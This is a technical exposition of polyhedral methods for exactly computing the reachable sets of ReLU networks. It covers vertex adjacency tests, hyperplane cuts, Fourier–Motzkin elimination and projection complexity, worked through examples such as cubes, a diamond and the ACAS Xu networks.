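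The combinatorial test requires a table of which vertices lie on which facets. Two vertices share an edge exactly when no third vertex lies on all the facets they have in common. Those facets intersect in the smallest face containing both vertices, and that face is an edge only if it contains no third vertex. A computer can store each vertex's facets as a string of bits, combine two strings to get the shared facets, and compare the result with every other string. *Attempting the impossible* (2024), a paper on enumerating the extreme rays of a very large cone, points out that these bit operations are fast and free of numerical errors. However, the test takes longer as the number of vertices grows.

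The rank test determines whether two vertices share an edge without checking other vertices. In a polytope of dimension $d$, they share an edge exactly when the normal vectors of their common facets have rank $d - 1$, because the facets' equations then define a line. For a flat polytope, $d$ is its own dimension, and the normals are taken within its affine hull. *Complexity Estimates for Fourier-Motzkin Elimination* (2018) states the test for cones in $n$ dimensions, with rank $n - 2$. The two versions agree because drawing rays from the origin through a $d$-dimensional polytope placed at height 1 gives a cone in $n = d + 1$ dimensions.

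*Complementary vertices and adjacency testing in polytopes* (2012) compares the running times of two tests for whether a pair of vertices is adjacent, in a polytope with $V$ vertices described by $n$ non-negative variables and a system of equations. The combinatorial test takes $O(nV)$ operations per pair, and the rank test takes $O(n^3)$. Applying the combinatorial test to all pairs takes time cubic in the number of vertices. *Computational topology with Regina* (2012) gives the same cubic time for this step in a program for three-dimensional topology.

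It is unclear whether the rank test is faster in practice when there are many vertices, although these figures imply that it should be. *Optimizing the double description method for normal surface enumeration* (2008) reports that Fukuda and Prodon got better results with the combinatorial test and argued that it often stops early. The combinatorial test can reject a pair as soon as it finds a third vertex on the facets the pair shares, so it has to check the whole list only for real edges.

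Counting common facets makes both tests faster. A pair of vertices with fewer than $d - 1$ common facets can't reach rank $d - 1$, so a method can reject it without running either test. For a simple polytope, one with exactly $d$ facets at every vertex, the count is enough, because two vertices share an edge exactly when they share $d - 1$ facets. A cube is simple, and cutting a simple polytope without touching any vertices leaves two simple pieces. A projection of a simple polytope may not be simple. For example, a four-dimensional cube can project to a rhombic dodecahedron in three dimensions, and 6 of its 14 vertices lie on four facets.

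All of this requires knowing the facets. Zago and colleagues store only vertices, so they test the midpoint of each pair instead. Two vertices $v$ and $w$ share an edge exactly when their midpoint is neither a weighted average of the vertices without $v$ nor a weighted average of the vertices without $w$. If they share an edge, any weighted average of vertices that equals the midpoint must use both $v$ and $w$. If they don't, the midpoint lies inside a larger face, and one can shift weight from $v$ and $w$ to other vertices of that face until one of the two has none left.

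Leaving out both ends at once can produce a false edge. In the kite with corners (−1, 0), (3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), the first two corners are opposite each other and have midpoint (1, 0). The segment between the other two corners does not contain (1, 0), so a test without both ends would wrongly count the diagonal between the first two as an edge. Leaving out only (−1, 0) gives the right answer, since (1, 0) lies in the triangle formed by the remaining corners. Zago and colleagues combine the two tests, one for each end, in a single mixed-integer program with a binary variable that selects the end to leave out. Two ordinary linear programs give the same answer.

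### A five-dimensional cube cut through its middle

The input sets of the ACAS Xu networks are five-dimensional boxes, so the cube $[-1,1]^5$ is a realistic first polytope. It has 32 vertices, which form 496 pairs. Two vertices share one facet for each coordinate in which they agree.

| Coordinates that differ | Pairs | Shared facets | Other vertices on all shared facets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 4 | 0 |
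| 2 | 160 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 160 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 80 | 1 | 14 |
| 5 | 16 | 0 | 30 |

The 80 pairs in the first row are the edges, because each pair shares the required four facets and no third vertex lies on all four.

The hyperplane $z_1 = 0$ cuts the cube into two halves. Of the cube's vertices, 16 have positive $z_1$ and 16 have negative $z_1$, which makes 256 pairs with opposite signs. Only 16 of these pairs are edges, the ones parallel to the first axis, and they cross the hyperplane at the 16 points $(0, \pm 1, \pm 1, \pm 1, \pm 1)$. Each half is again a box with 80 edges and 32 vertices, 16 old and 16 new.

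A method without an edge test would apply the formula to all 256 pairs. It would produce 81 different points, 65 of them redundant, and each half's list would have 97 points instead of 32. At the next cut, $z_2 = 0$, each half would have 1,225 pairs with opposite signs, although only 16 of its edges cross the hyperplane.

With a facet table, we can find the cube's edges by counting shared facets, because the cube is a simple polytope. With vertices alone, the midpoint test takes 576 linear programs for the 496 pairs. Each of the 80 edges needs two, and every other pair needs only one because in a cube the first attempt succeeds for those pairs. Testing only the pairs with opposite signs would reduce the total to 272, which is still a lot for a representation whose appeal is that it gives a neuron's range without any linear programs.

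Described by inequalities, the cube has 10 rows. For the active half, the method adds $-z_1 \le 0$, which makes the old row $-z_1 \le 1$ redundant, so it stores 11 rows when 10 would be enough. The range of each coordinate is known from the start because the polytope is a box. Cutting the box of a 784-pixel image in the same way adds one row to the inequality representation, or $2^{783}$ new vertices to the vertex representation.

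### The edges after a cut

The method in *Polyhedral Complex Extraction from ReLU Networks using Edge Subdivision* (Berzins, 2023) stores only vertices and edges and updates both for each neuron, so it doesn't have to search for the edges again after every cut. The hyperplane splits each edge it crosses into two, which meet at the crossing point. The cut also creates new edges within the hyperplane, where it cuts two-dimensional faces. If the hyperplane cuts such a face without passing through a vertex, it crosses exactly two of the face's edges, and the new edge joins the two crossing points.

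Comparing all pairs of crossing edges to see which share a face takes memory quadratic in the number of edges, and Berzins found this infeasible even for networks of moderate size. He instead uses the facets each edge lies on, which his method records as zeros in a list of signs. In a simple polytope of dimension $d$, an edge lies on $d - 1$ facets, and leaving out any one of them gives a two-dimensional face that contains the edge. The method lists these faces for every crossing edge. Each face appears twice, and each matching pair of entries gives a new edge. In the cube, 16 crossing edges with four faces each make 64 entries, which pair up into 32 new edges.

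Berzins calculates that each step (finding signs, comparing the ends of each edge, computing crossing points and matching faces) takes time linear in the number of vertices or edges it handles. Matching faces in linear time requires hash tables. His program sorts the entries instead, which adds a logarithmic factor.

### The diamond cut twice

The diamond in the earlier example has corners (2, −1), (0, 1), (−2, −1) and (0, −3). The stepReLU method cut it along $z_1 = 0$ and projected the inactive half before making the second cut. To keep the cuts separate from the projections, we now make both cuts before ReLU sets any coordinate to zero.

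At the first cut, $z_1$ is positive at (2, −1), negative at (−2, −1) and zero at (0, 1) and (0, −3). The hyperplane cuts the diamond through the two corners where $z_1$ is zero, so it creates no new vertices. Each half is a triangle with those two corners and a third, which is (2, −1) for the active half and (−2, −1) for the inactive half.

The cut does create an edge. It connects (0, 1) and (0, −3), which were opposite corners of the diamond, and is a side of both triangles.

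The second cut, at $z_2 = 0$, divides each triangle. In the active triangle, only the vertex (0, 1) has positive $z_2$, so the line crosses the two sides that meet there. On the side to (2, −1), the fraction in the formula is $1/(1+1) = 1/2$ and the crossing point is (1, 0). On the side to (0, −3), the fraction is $1/(1+3) = 1/4$ and the crossing point is (0, 0). The upper part is the triangle (0, 1), (0, 0), (1, 0), and the lower part is the quadrilateral (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, −1), (0, −3). The other triangle is a mirror image and divides the same way.

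The point (0, 0) is in the interior of the original diamond and lies on an edge only after the first cut. If a method took all crossing points from the original four edges, it would find only (1, 0) and (−1, 0) on the line $z_2 = 0$. The part where both neurons are active would then have only the corners (0, 1) and (1, 0), so the method would compute a line segment instead of the triangle.

Inequalities avoid this problem. Adding $-z_1 \le 0$ and $-z_2 \le 0$ to the diamond's four rows describes the upper triangle correctly, and (0, 0) is the point where both new rows hold with equality. The list now has six rows, but the triangle has only three sides, and the rows $z_1 - z_2 \le 3$, $-z_1 + z_2 \le 1$ and $-z_1 - z_2 \le 3$ are redundant.

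### An algorithm that misses vertices

Zago and colleagues compute the crossing points for all neurons of a layer from the edges the polytope had before any cut. They noticed the missing point in two dimensions, so their exact algorithm checks whether the origin lies in the polytope and, if it does, adds it to the list. This corrects the error in the plane, because the two activation lines meet only at the origin.

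The repair isn't enough in three dimensions. If the inputs to a layer of three neurons fill the cube $[-1,1]^3$, all three neurons are active on the smaller cube $[0,1]^3$, which has eight vertices. The printed algorithm finds (1, 1, 1), the edge crossings (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), and the origin. It misses (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the centres of three faces of the original cube. Each is where two activation hyperplanes meet on a face, so it is neither on an edge of the original cube nor at the origin.

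The convex hull of the five points has only half the volume of the smaller cube. It excludes the point (0.8, 0.2, 0.2), which satisfies $z_1 > z_2 + z_3$, while none of the five points does. The layer does output this point, and no other part of the cube produces it, because all its coordinates are positive. The computed set therefore does not contain the whole reachable set. It could miss an unsafe region around this point, so an empty intersection with the unsafe outputs does not prove that the network is safe.

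The error is in the proof's step from one hyperplane to several. Zago and colleagues correctly show that cutting a polytope with one hyperplane creates new vertices only on its edges, and then extend this by induction to all the hyperplanes of a layer. But the second step of the induction applies to the edges of the polytope left by the first cut, and some of those edges are new. Cutting with one neuron's hyperplane at a time and updating the edges after each cut would fix the error.

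The paper reports that 43 of the 45 ACAS Xu networks satisfy a property that limits the "clear of conflict" score when the other aircraft is distant and slow, and that the program ran out of time on the other two. These verdicts may well be correct, since the published results of Reluplex, a verifier that searches for violations directly, show the same property holding for 41 networks. But if the program follows the printed algorithm, the error means that its computation does not prove them.

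### Hyperplanes that touch the polytope or pass through a vertex

A hyperplane can touch a polytope without cutting it. On the diamond, a neuron with the input $z_1 + 2$ is positive everywhere except at the corner (−2, −1), where it is zero. A neuron with the input $z_1 + z_2 - 1$ is zero along the whole side from (0, 1) to (2, −1) and negative elsewhere. The first neuron counts as active and the second as inactive, and neither requires a cut.

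If the hyperplane only touches a face of the polytope, cutting would produce the whole polytope on one side and only that face on the other. The result would still be exact, but every later layer would have to process the face a second time. The strict inequalities in $\ell < 0 < u$ prevent this, as does requiring the neuron's pre-activation to be positive at one or more vertices and negative at one or more others. If the pre-activation is zero at every vertex, the polytope lies inside the hyperplane, and treating the neuron as active or inactive gives the same result. This happens when a piece has shrunk to the origin and a neuron in the next layer has no bias.

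If the hyperplane cuts the polytope and also passes through some of its vertices, those vertices belong to both halves. An edge with one end on the hyperplane gets no new vertex, because the formula would only return that end. Zago and colleagues therefore give positive, zero and negative coordinates the signs 1, 0 and −1, and compute a crossing point only if the signs at an edge's two ends differ by 2.

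Edges need more care because two old vertices that did not share an edge can share one after a cut, as the diamond's first cut showed. *Symbolic Computation of Sequential Equilibria* warns of the same effect for cones, where a pair of rays may become adjacent only after a later restriction. In an edge update based on two-dimensional faces, the new edge in a face may therefore end at an old vertex instead of a crossing point. A cut through an old vertex can also leave a polytope that is no longer simple. If a plane passes through a corner of a three-dimensional cube and two of the corner's three edges run to the active side, the corner lies on four facets of the active half. Counting shared facets then no longer identifies the edges reliably.

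Berzins excludes these cases by assuming that no vertex lies on the next hyperplane, relying on a theorem by Grigsby and Lindsey that almost every ReLU network satisfies this condition. Networks with small round weights, like the one in the example, are the exceptions. In floating-point arithmetic, a value that should be exactly zero may come out as a tiny positive or negative number. In networks with four layers of 10 neurons, Berzins evaluated neurons at vertices where their inputs should have been zero and found errors of up to about one ten-millionth of the width of the input domain. A program that uses the signs of such values directly may cut off a sliver that doesn't exist or store nearly the same vertex twice, so it needs a tolerance within which it treats values as zero. The tolerance slightly moves the boundary of a piece, and the result is exact only up to rounding.

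## Applying the weights and setting inactive neurons to zero

After the cuts, each part of the polytope has one pattern of active and inactive neurons, and on that part the whole layer is a single affine map,

$$y = Mx + c, \qquad M = PW, \quad c = P\theta,$$

with weights $W$, bias $\theta$ and the matrix $P$ that sets the inactive coordinates to zero. With vertices, one applies this map to each point in the list. With inequalities, the work depends on whether the map is one-to-one on the part, meaning that different inputs always give different outputs. If it is, matrix multiplication gives the new inequalities. If it isn't, one has to eliminate variables, and the list can grow enormously.

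### Vertices: one matrix for every point

An affine map preserves weighted averages, so it maps the convex hull of a set of points to the convex hull of their images. Yang and colleagues set neurons to zero one at a time, each time multiplying by an identity matrix with one diagonal entry changed to 0. The product of these matrices is $P$. In a layer with 50 inputs and 50 neurons, mapping a vertex takes 2,500 multiplications, so a piece with 32 vertices takes 80,000, which is trivial for a computer.

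The image of a vertex may not be a vertex. If the map is one-to-one on the polytope, all vertices remain vertices, and a table of which faces contain which others stays valid. Otherwise, some vertices may map to the same point, and some may land inside the image. For example, projecting a cube along the line between two opposite corners gives a hexagon. Six of the cube's vertices become the hexagon's corners, and the other two both land at its center.

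Yang and colleagues write that an affine transformation changes the vertices of a polytope but preserves the arrangement of its faces. This is true only if the map is one-to-one. Their program does not depend on this claim, because it keeps the faces of each piece in the input space, where nothing is projected.

### Inequalities: solving for the input

Let the part be $\{x : Ax \le b\}$, and suppose first that it is not flat. The map is then one-to-one exactly when the columns of $M$ are linearly independent. In that case $M$ has a left inverse, a matrix $L$ with $LM = I$, and one choice is $L = (M^{\top}M)^{-1}M^{\top}$. Every output satisfies $y - c = Mx$, so $x = L(y - c)$. Substituting this into the old inequalities gives the image:

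$$\{\, y : AL(y-c) \le b,\;\; (I - ML)(y-c) = 0 \,\}.$$

The equations hold for exactly the points $y$ that the map can reach from some $x$, and the inequalities restrict these to the points whose $x$ lies in the part. The number of inequalities stays the same. If $x$ has $n$ coordinates and $y$ has $n'$, there are also $n' - n$ independent equations. This applies to every layer with at least as many neurons as inputs, provided that its weight matrix has full rank and enough of its neurons are active. For example, if a square enters a layer of 50 active neurons, its image is described by 4 inequalities and 48 equations.

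An inactive neuron does not have to cause any difficulty. In the small network from the stepReLU paper, with two inputs and three neurons, the outputs where only the second neuron is inactive are $y_1 = 2x_1 + 0.5$, $y_2 = 0$ and $y_3 = x_1 + x_2 - 0.5$. The two nonzero outputs are enough to recover the input:

$$x_1 = \tfrac12 y_1 - \tfrac14, \qquad x_2 = y_3 - \tfrac12 y_1 + \tfrac34.$$

The condition for the second neuron to be inactive, $x_1 - x_2 \le 1$, becomes $y_1 - y_3 \le 2$. The other inequalities follow in the same way, and the only equation is $y_2 = 0$.

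If the part is flat, with dimension $k$, the same test applies to its affine hull. The points of the hull have the form $x = x_0 + Bt$, where $t$ has $k$ coordinates. The part's inequalities become inequalities in $t$, and the map is one-to-one on the part exactly when $MB$ has rank $k$.

Flatness makes a big difference to the amount of work. If a full-dimensional polytope enters a layer with an invertible $W$, a single inactive neuron makes elimination necessary. But a five-dimensional piece in a 50-dimensional space can usually have 40 of its coordinates set to zero and still be five-dimensional, because the other 10 determine the point. (If they only just determine it, $L$ has very large entries, which magnify rounding errors.)

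To use this, a program has to know the affine hull. Jones, Kerrigan and Maciejowski (2004), in *Equality Set Projection*, find it by solving one linear program per inequality to minimise $A_i x - b_i$ over the polytope. If the minimum is zero, the inequality holds with equality at every point of the polytope. They also show that projecting a polytope's affine hull gives the affine hull of its projection. A program that knows the affine hull at one layer can therefore compute the next one by linear algebra, without repeating the linear programs.

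### When a piece loses dimension

Suppose a network has $d$ inputs and its input polytope is $d$-dimensional. Each piece then comes from a $d$-dimensional part of the input polytope. If only $a < d$ neurons in some layer are active on that part, the layer's other outputs are zero, so the piece has at most $a$ dimensions after that layer. Later layers cannot restore the lost dimensions, because they apply affine maps to the piece, and an affine map cannot raise a set's dimension. That layer or an earlier one therefore applied a map that was not one-to-one on the piece, and a method that stores inequalities had to eliminate variables.

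Conversely, for almost all weights, a piece keeps all its dimensions if every layer has at least $d$ active neurons on that piece. An output layer without ReLU counts as having all its neurons active.

The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs and five outputs. With weights in general position, their pieces lose dimension only where fewer than five of a layer's 50 neurons are active. In the three-input network that Xiang and colleagues used to test ExactReach, 29 of a layer's 128 activation patterns have fewer than three active neurons. That network has two outputs, so every piece that is still three-dimensional after the last hidden layer loses a dimension in the output layer.

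Projection is much harder for a classifier whose input set allows changes to all 784 pixels. If 100 neurons of its first layer are active on some part of that set, the piece loses at least 684 dimensions at once. Projecting to a single output is easy by comparison, however many dimensions disappear, because the image is an interval and two linear programs find its ends. The digit networks of Tran and colleagues, with seven changing pixels and one output, need only this easier projection in their last layer.

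### Fourier–Motzkin elimination

Jones and colleagues point out that computing an affine image is equivalent to computing a projection. The pairs $(x, y)$ with $Ax \le b$ and $y = Mx + c$ form a polytope, and projecting it onto $y$ gives the image. If the part has $k$ dimensions and its image has $r$, the equations express $r$ of the part's coordinates in terms of $y$. The other $k - r$ coordinates do not affect the output and appear only in inequalities, so these are the variables to eliminate. There are as many of them as dimensions lost, regardless of how many neurons are inactive.

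The classical method is Fourier–Motzkin elimination, which Joseph Fourier described in the 1820s and Theodore Motzkin rediscovered in 1936. It removes one variable at a time. To eliminate $x_s$, one solves every inequality that contains it for $x_s$. If its coefficient is positive, the result is an upper bound $x_s \le u_i$, and if it is negative, a lower bound $x_s \ge \ell_j$, where $u_i$ and $\ell_j$ depend only on the other variables. One then writes down

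$$\ell_j \le u_i$$

for every pair of a lower and an upper bound, and copies the inequalities that do not contain $x_s$.

A suitable value of $x_s$ exists exactly when the largest lower bound is no greater than the smallest upper bound. This is true exactly when all the new inequalities hold, so the new system describes the projection exactly. If the original system has $p$ upper bounds on $x_s$, $q$ lower bounds and $r$ inequalities without $x_s$, the new system has $pq + r$ inequalities.

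Suppose 12 inequalities consist of six upper and six lower bounds on the first variable. Eliminating that variable gives 6 × 6 = 36 inequalities. If these split evenly into upper and lower bounds on the second variable, eliminating it gives 324, and a third even split gives 26,244. *Accelerating Fourier–Motzkin elimination* (Khanna, 2026) proves that even splits are the worst case and that $t$ eliminations starting from $m \ge 4$ inequalities produce at most $4(m/4)^{2^t}$. The worst-case growth is doubly exponential because the exponent $2^t$ doubles with each variable eliminated.

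Equations don't cause this growth if a program treats them as equations. If an equation contains $x_s$, the program can solve it for $x_s$ and substitute, which turns $p$ upper and $q$ lower bounds into $p + q$ inequalities. If the program instead stores the equation as two opposite inequalities and eliminates $x_s$ in the usual way, it gets $(p+1)(q+1)$ inequalities. For six bounds of each kind, that is 49 instead of 12. Since the pieces of a ReLU network are often flat, with many equations, this mistake would add a lot of computation.

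The order in which variables are eliminated also affects the running time. The usual rule is to eliminate the variable that produces the fewest inequalities, counting redundant ones. On Khanna's test systems, this rule was much slower than a random order. Khanna instead tries eliminating each remaining variable, removes the redundant inequalities from every result and keeps the system with the fewest inequalities. On some random polytopes, this was 6 to 25 times as fast as a fixed order. The trials take extra computing resources, but they can run in parallel.

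### The elimination in the example

In the diamond example, the part where the first neuron is active and the second is inactive has six inequalities, four from the diamond plus $z_1 \ge 0$ and $z_2 \le 0$. Setting the second neuron to zero means eliminating $z_2$ and then adding the equation $z_2 = 0$.

Three of the inequalities give upper bounds on $z_2$ and two give lower bounds. They combine as follows:

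| | $z_2 \ge z_1 - 3$ | $z_2 \ge -z_1 - 3$ |
|---|---|---|
| $z_2 \le 1 - z_1$ | $z_1 \le 2$ | $0 \le 4$ |
| $z_2 \le 1 + z_1$ | $0 \le 4$ | $z_1 \ge -2$ |
| $z_2 \le 0$ | $z_1 \le 3$ | $z_1 \ge -3$ |

Adding $z_1 \ge 0$, which does not contain $z_2$, gives seven inequalities. All but $z_1 \ge 0$ and $z_1 \le 2$ are redundant, so the image is the segment from (0, 0) to (2, 0).

The same part has the vertices (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, −1) and (0, −3). Setting the second coordinate to zero turns them into (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 0), which gives the same segment directly. This list has redundant entries too, since (0, 0) appears twice and (1, 0) lies between the endpoints.

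### Waste and unavoidable size

Most of the growth in Fourier–Motzkin elimination is waste. Every inequality that holds on the projection follows from a combination of the original inequalities, with non-negative multipliers, in which the eliminated variables cancel out. Khanna proves that it is enough to consider combinations of at most $t + 1$ inequalities when eliminating $t$ variables. A projection that is not flat therefore has at most

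$$\sum_{k=1}^{t+1} \binom{m}{k}$$

facets. For 12 inequalities and three variables, this is 793, compared with the 26,244 inequalities that the elimination can produce.

A program that removes all redundant inequalities after each step avoids the doubly exponential growth, but it has to test the inequalities for redundancy. With few inputs, the lists then stay manageable. *Complexity Estimates for Fourier-Motzkin Elimination* gives a bound of order $m^{\lfloor n/2 \rfloor}$ on the number of facets of any projection of a polyhedron with $m$ inequalities in $n$ variables. A piece of an ACAS Xu network has at most five dimensions, so if we describe it with five coordinates, the number of facets after a projection grows at most as $m^2$.

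In high dimensions, the projection itself can need a huge number of inequalities. The $d$-dimensional cross-polytope, with its $2^d$ facets, is an example. With an additional variable $t_i$ as an upper bound on each $|x_i|$, only $2d + 1$ inequalities describe a polytope that projects onto it:

$$-t_i \le x_i \le t_i \;\;(i = 1, \dots, d), \qquad t_1 + \dots + t_d \le 1.$$

Eliminating the variables $t_i$ leaves the cross-polytope. For $d = 20$, this turns 41 inequalities into 1,048,576, none of them redundant. Any method that outputs the result as a list of inequalities must include all of them.

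A linear layer can cause the same growth. Suppose a layer has 40 non-negative inputs that add up to 1, and 20 outputs, where output $i$ is input $i$ minus input $20 + i$. The input set is a simplex, the higher-dimensional equivalent of a triangle, with 40 vertices and 40 facets. The layer maps its vertices to the 40 vertices of the 20-dimensional cross-polytope, so the list of vertices stays the same length while the list of inequalities grows to more than a million. *Complexity of Computing the Projection of Polytopes* (Tiwary, 2008) gives a general construction of this kind, which shows that every polytope with $m$ vertices is a projection of a simplex with $m$ vertices.

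### A 20-dimensional box with three outputs

A high-dimensional box has many vertices, but its image under a projection can have far fewer. Suppose a linear layer maps a 20-dimensional box to 3 outputs, with weights in general position. The box has 40 inequalities and $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ vertices. Each facet of the image is a parallelogram spanned by the images of two of the box's 20 edge directions. There are 190 pairs of directions, and each pair gives two opposite facets, so the image has 380 facets. A polyhedron with 380 four-sided facets has 760 edges and, by Euler's formula, 382 vertices.

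Both descriptions of the image are short, but the direct vertex method has to map all 1,048,576 vertices of the box and then discard 1,048,194 of them.

By contrast, Fourier–Motzkin elimination starts from only 40 inequalities but generates many more as it runs. Solving the three output equations for three of the 20 inputs leaves 17 variables to eliminate. If a program removes every redundant inequality after each step, the system has 44 inequalities after the first step, 50 after the second, and never more than the final 380. Even so, the last step generates 29,584 inequalities before the redundant ones are removed. If the program removed only trivial inequalities such as $0 \le 4$, there would be about 39,000 after four steps, with 13 variables still to eliminate.

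The image has few facets and vertices because it has only three dimensions. If the same box is mapped to 10 outputs, as in a digit classifier, the image has 335,920 facets and 524,288 vertices, so both forms are long. Half of the box's vertices map to vertices of the image.

### How hard projection is

Since the output can be exponentially longer than the input, it makes little sense to ask for an algorithm that runs in polynomial time in the length of the input. Tiwary instead asks whether an algorithm can run in polynomial time in the lengths of the input and the output together. The answer depends on which form of the polytope is available and which form of its projection one wants:

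| Available | Vertices wanted | Inequalities wanted | Both wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertices | polynomial | as hard as vertex enumeration | as hard as vertex enumeration |
| Inequalities | NP-hard | NP-hard | as hard as vertex enumeration |
| Both | polynomial | as hard as vertex enumeration | as hard as vertex enumeration |

The polynomial entries use the direct method, which maps every vertex and then solves one linear program per point to find the redundant points. For the NP-hard entries, no polynomial algorithm exists unless P = NP. When Tiwary wrote, nobody had found an algorithm for vertex enumeration that was polynomial in this sense, or proved that the problem was NP-hard.

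The proof for inequalities uses the NP-complete problem of deciding whether a polytope $Q_1$, given by inequalities, has a point outside a polytope $Q_2$, given by vertices. A short system of inequalities and equations can describe the intersection of the two, using one extra variable for the weight of each vertex of $Q_2$. Projecting these variables away leaves the intersection, which equals $Q_1$ exactly when $Q_1$ lies inside $Q_2$. So even checking whether a given list of inequalities describes a projection is hard, let alone computing the list.

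The NP-hardness of going from inequalities to vertices has a weaker basis. Tiwary derives it from a construction by Egon Balas, but *Complexity Estimates for Fourier-Motzkin Elimination* reports flaws in that construction and its proof. It also offers an improved version, which may be enough to support Tiwary's result.

Computing both the vertices and the facets of a projection can be easier than computing only one of the two lists, partly because the time allowed grows with the length of the output. Each list can also be used to check the other. Tiwary's algorithm keeps a list of the vertices found so far and enumerates the facets of their convex hull. If one of these is not a facet of the projection, a linear program finds a new vertex beyond it. Both lists are complete once every facet of the hull is a facet of the projection.

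These hardness results hold when the dimension of the polytopes can grow without limit. They do not rule out fast algorithms for networks with five inputs, but they do apply to methods that should also work for images with hundreds of pixels.

Computing a projection is easier when it is non-degenerate, which Tiwary defines as having no direction parallel to a proper face of the polytope. One can then compute the new inequalities from the old ones in time polynomial in the size of the input and output. Randomly chosen directions are non-degenerate with probability 1, so the result covers an output layer with random weights.

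It usually does not cover setting neurons to zero, because the cuts create faces parallel to the directions of projection. If neuron $i$ is active on a piece and its activation hyperplane cut the polytope, the piece usually has a facet on which $z_i = 0$. The projection removes directions along which all active coordinates, including $z_i$, stay constant, so these directions are parallel to that facet. In the example, the side from (0, 0) to (0, −3) lies on the first neuron's activation line, and setting $z_2$ to zero shrinks it to the point (0, 0).

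### Projecting without intermediate steps

Fourier–Motzkin elimination computes a projection for every variable it removes, although only the last one is needed. Block elimination removes the variables all at once by combining the inequalities with non-negative multipliers that make those variables cancel. These multipliers form a cone, and each of its extreme rays gives an inequality of the projection. Enumerating the rays can take exponential time, and many of the inequalities may be redundant. For a single variable, the rays correspond to the pairs and the copied rows of Fourier–Motzkin elimination, so the example would again give seven inequalities.

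Jones and colleagues developed equality set projection to avoid both the intermediate projections and the vertices. Every facet of a projection is the image of some face of the original polytope, and one can identify that face by its equality set, the set of inequalities that hold with equality on all of it. The algorithm finds these sets one after another:

1. It follows a random ray from the interior of the projection to the boundary. A linear program finds the point where the ray leaves, and the inequalities that hold with equality there give a first facet.
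2. It computes the ridges of this facet, which are its own facets. (For a three-dimensional projection, the ridges are edges.)
3. Exactly two facets meet at each ridge. For every ridge with only one known facet, a linear program finds the other one.
4. It repeats the last two steps until both facets at every ridge are known.

For a polytope in general position, the number of linear programs per facet does not depend on how many facets the projection has. For each facet, Jones and colleagues count one linear program in all the variables and about $q - t$ smaller ones, where $q$ is the number of inequalities and $t$ is the number of variables to eliminate. The 20-dimensional box with three outputs needs about 24 linear programs for each of 380 facets, or roughly 9,000 in total. Each has at most 20 variables and 40 inequalities, and the algorithm never lists the million vertices.

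Jones and colleagues compared a Matlab version of equality set projection with Fourier–Motzkin elimination, block elimination and a method that enumerates the vertices, projects them and computes their convex hull. In one test, they projected rotated hypercubes of increasing dimension, up to at least 50, to four dimensions. A 50-dimensional hypercube has 100 facets but about $10^{15}$ vertices, and its four-dimensional projection has 39,200 facets if the rotation is in general position. Equality set projection handled much higher dimensions than the other methods. It was slower on small problems, which they attributed mostly to Matlab.

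Degenerate projections take more work. If a face loses dimension when it becomes a facet of the projection, like the side of the example that shrinks to a point, the algorithm may have to call itself to find that facet's ridges. Jones and colleagues warn that there can be many such calls and that other methods may then be faster. Cuts by active neurons produce such faces, so the hypercube results probably overstate how well the algorithm performs when used to set neurons to zero.

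In *Projection of polyhedral sets*, Huynh et al. likewise found no method that was best for every kind of input, and they considered redundancy, rounding errors and degeneracy especially important in practice. The software library JuliaPolyhedra offers Fourier–Motzkin elimination, block elimination and projecting the vertices. Its documentation suggests that block elimination may be faster when there are many variables to eliminate, and recommends projecting the vertices when the program has already computed them.

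## Converting between inequalities and vertices

Yang and colleagues pointed out that early tools used inequalities when cutting polytopes and vertices when applying weights and projections, so the tools kept converting between the two.

A tool that processes a layer's neurons one at a time can convert the same piece many times. If 25 of the layer's 50 neurons are inactive on a piece, the tool converts it to vertices and back 26 times, once to apply the weights and once for each inactive neuron. Making all the cuts first and then multiplying by $M = PW$ would require converting it to vertices and back only once. *NNV* (Tran, Yang and colleagues, 2020) names these conversions and the affine maps as the main drawbacks of the toolbox's polyhedron method, which timed out on most of the ACAS Xu networks.

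Program analysis computes the values that a program's variables can take, and it has the same problem with polyhedra. *Applications of Polyhedral Computations to the Analysis and Verification* recommends being able to switch between inequalities and vertices.

### One computation for both directions

Vertex enumeration and facet enumeration are the same computation applied to two different polytopes. If a polytope has the origin in its interior and the vertices $v_1, \dots, v_n$, its polar is the polytope

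$$\{\, y : v_i \cdot y \le 1 \text{ for } i = 1, \dots, n \,\}.$$

Taking the polar of a polytope exchanges vertices and facets (Fukuda, *Frequently Asked Questions in Polyhedral Computation*, 2004). Each vertex $w$ of the polar gives one facet of the original polytope, with the inequality $w \cdot x \le 1$, so a program can find a polytope's inequalities by enumerating the vertices of its polar.

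The diamond from the earlier example has its centre at (0, −1). Moving the centre to the origin puts the corners at (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). The polar has the inequalities $2y_1 \le 1$, $2y_2 \le 1$, $-2y_1 \le 1$ and $-2y_2 \le 1$, so it is a square with corners $(\pm\frac12, \pm\frac12)$. The square's corner $(\frac12, \frac12)$ corresponds to the inequality $\frac12 z_1 + \frac12(z_2 + 1) \le 1$, which simplifies to $z_1 + z_2 \le 1$. The other three corners give the diamond's other three inequalities.

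If the polytope has fewer dimensions than the space it lies in, the program first has to choose coordinates within its affine hull. A five-dimensional piece in a layer of 50 neurons is then described by five coordinates instead of 50.

### Double description

The double description method is named for the two descriptions of the same polytope, inequalities and vertices, that it keeps at every stage. Motzkin and three colleagues published it in 1953, although *A Facet Enumeration Algorithm for Convex Polytopes* (2019) traces it back to Fourier in 1827. Fukuda and Prodon returned to it in *Double description method revisited* (1996), and Fukuda's library cddlib implements it.

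Double description starts from a polytope whose vertices are easy to list, such as a box, and adds the remaining inequalities one at a time. Adding $a \cdot x \le b$ cuts the polytope in the same way as a neuron with input $s(x) = b - a \cdot x$ does in a method that stores vertices. Double description computes the vertices of the active half and discards the vertices where $s(x) < 0$. The method for networks also needs the inactive half, so it puts those vertices in a second list.

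A tool that still has the vertices from before a cut therefore needs only one update to get the vertices of each half. *An Iterative Vertex Enumeration Method for Objective Space Based Vector Optimization Algorithms* (2019) describes a similar saving in optimisation software, where an existing program recomputed all vertices in each round although the polytope had changed only by a cut. For a ReLU network, suppose 100 hyperplanes cut the sets that lead to one piece. Updating the vertices at every cut takes 100 updates, while starting again from the input box each time takes $1 + 2 + \dots + 100 = 5{,}050$ updates.

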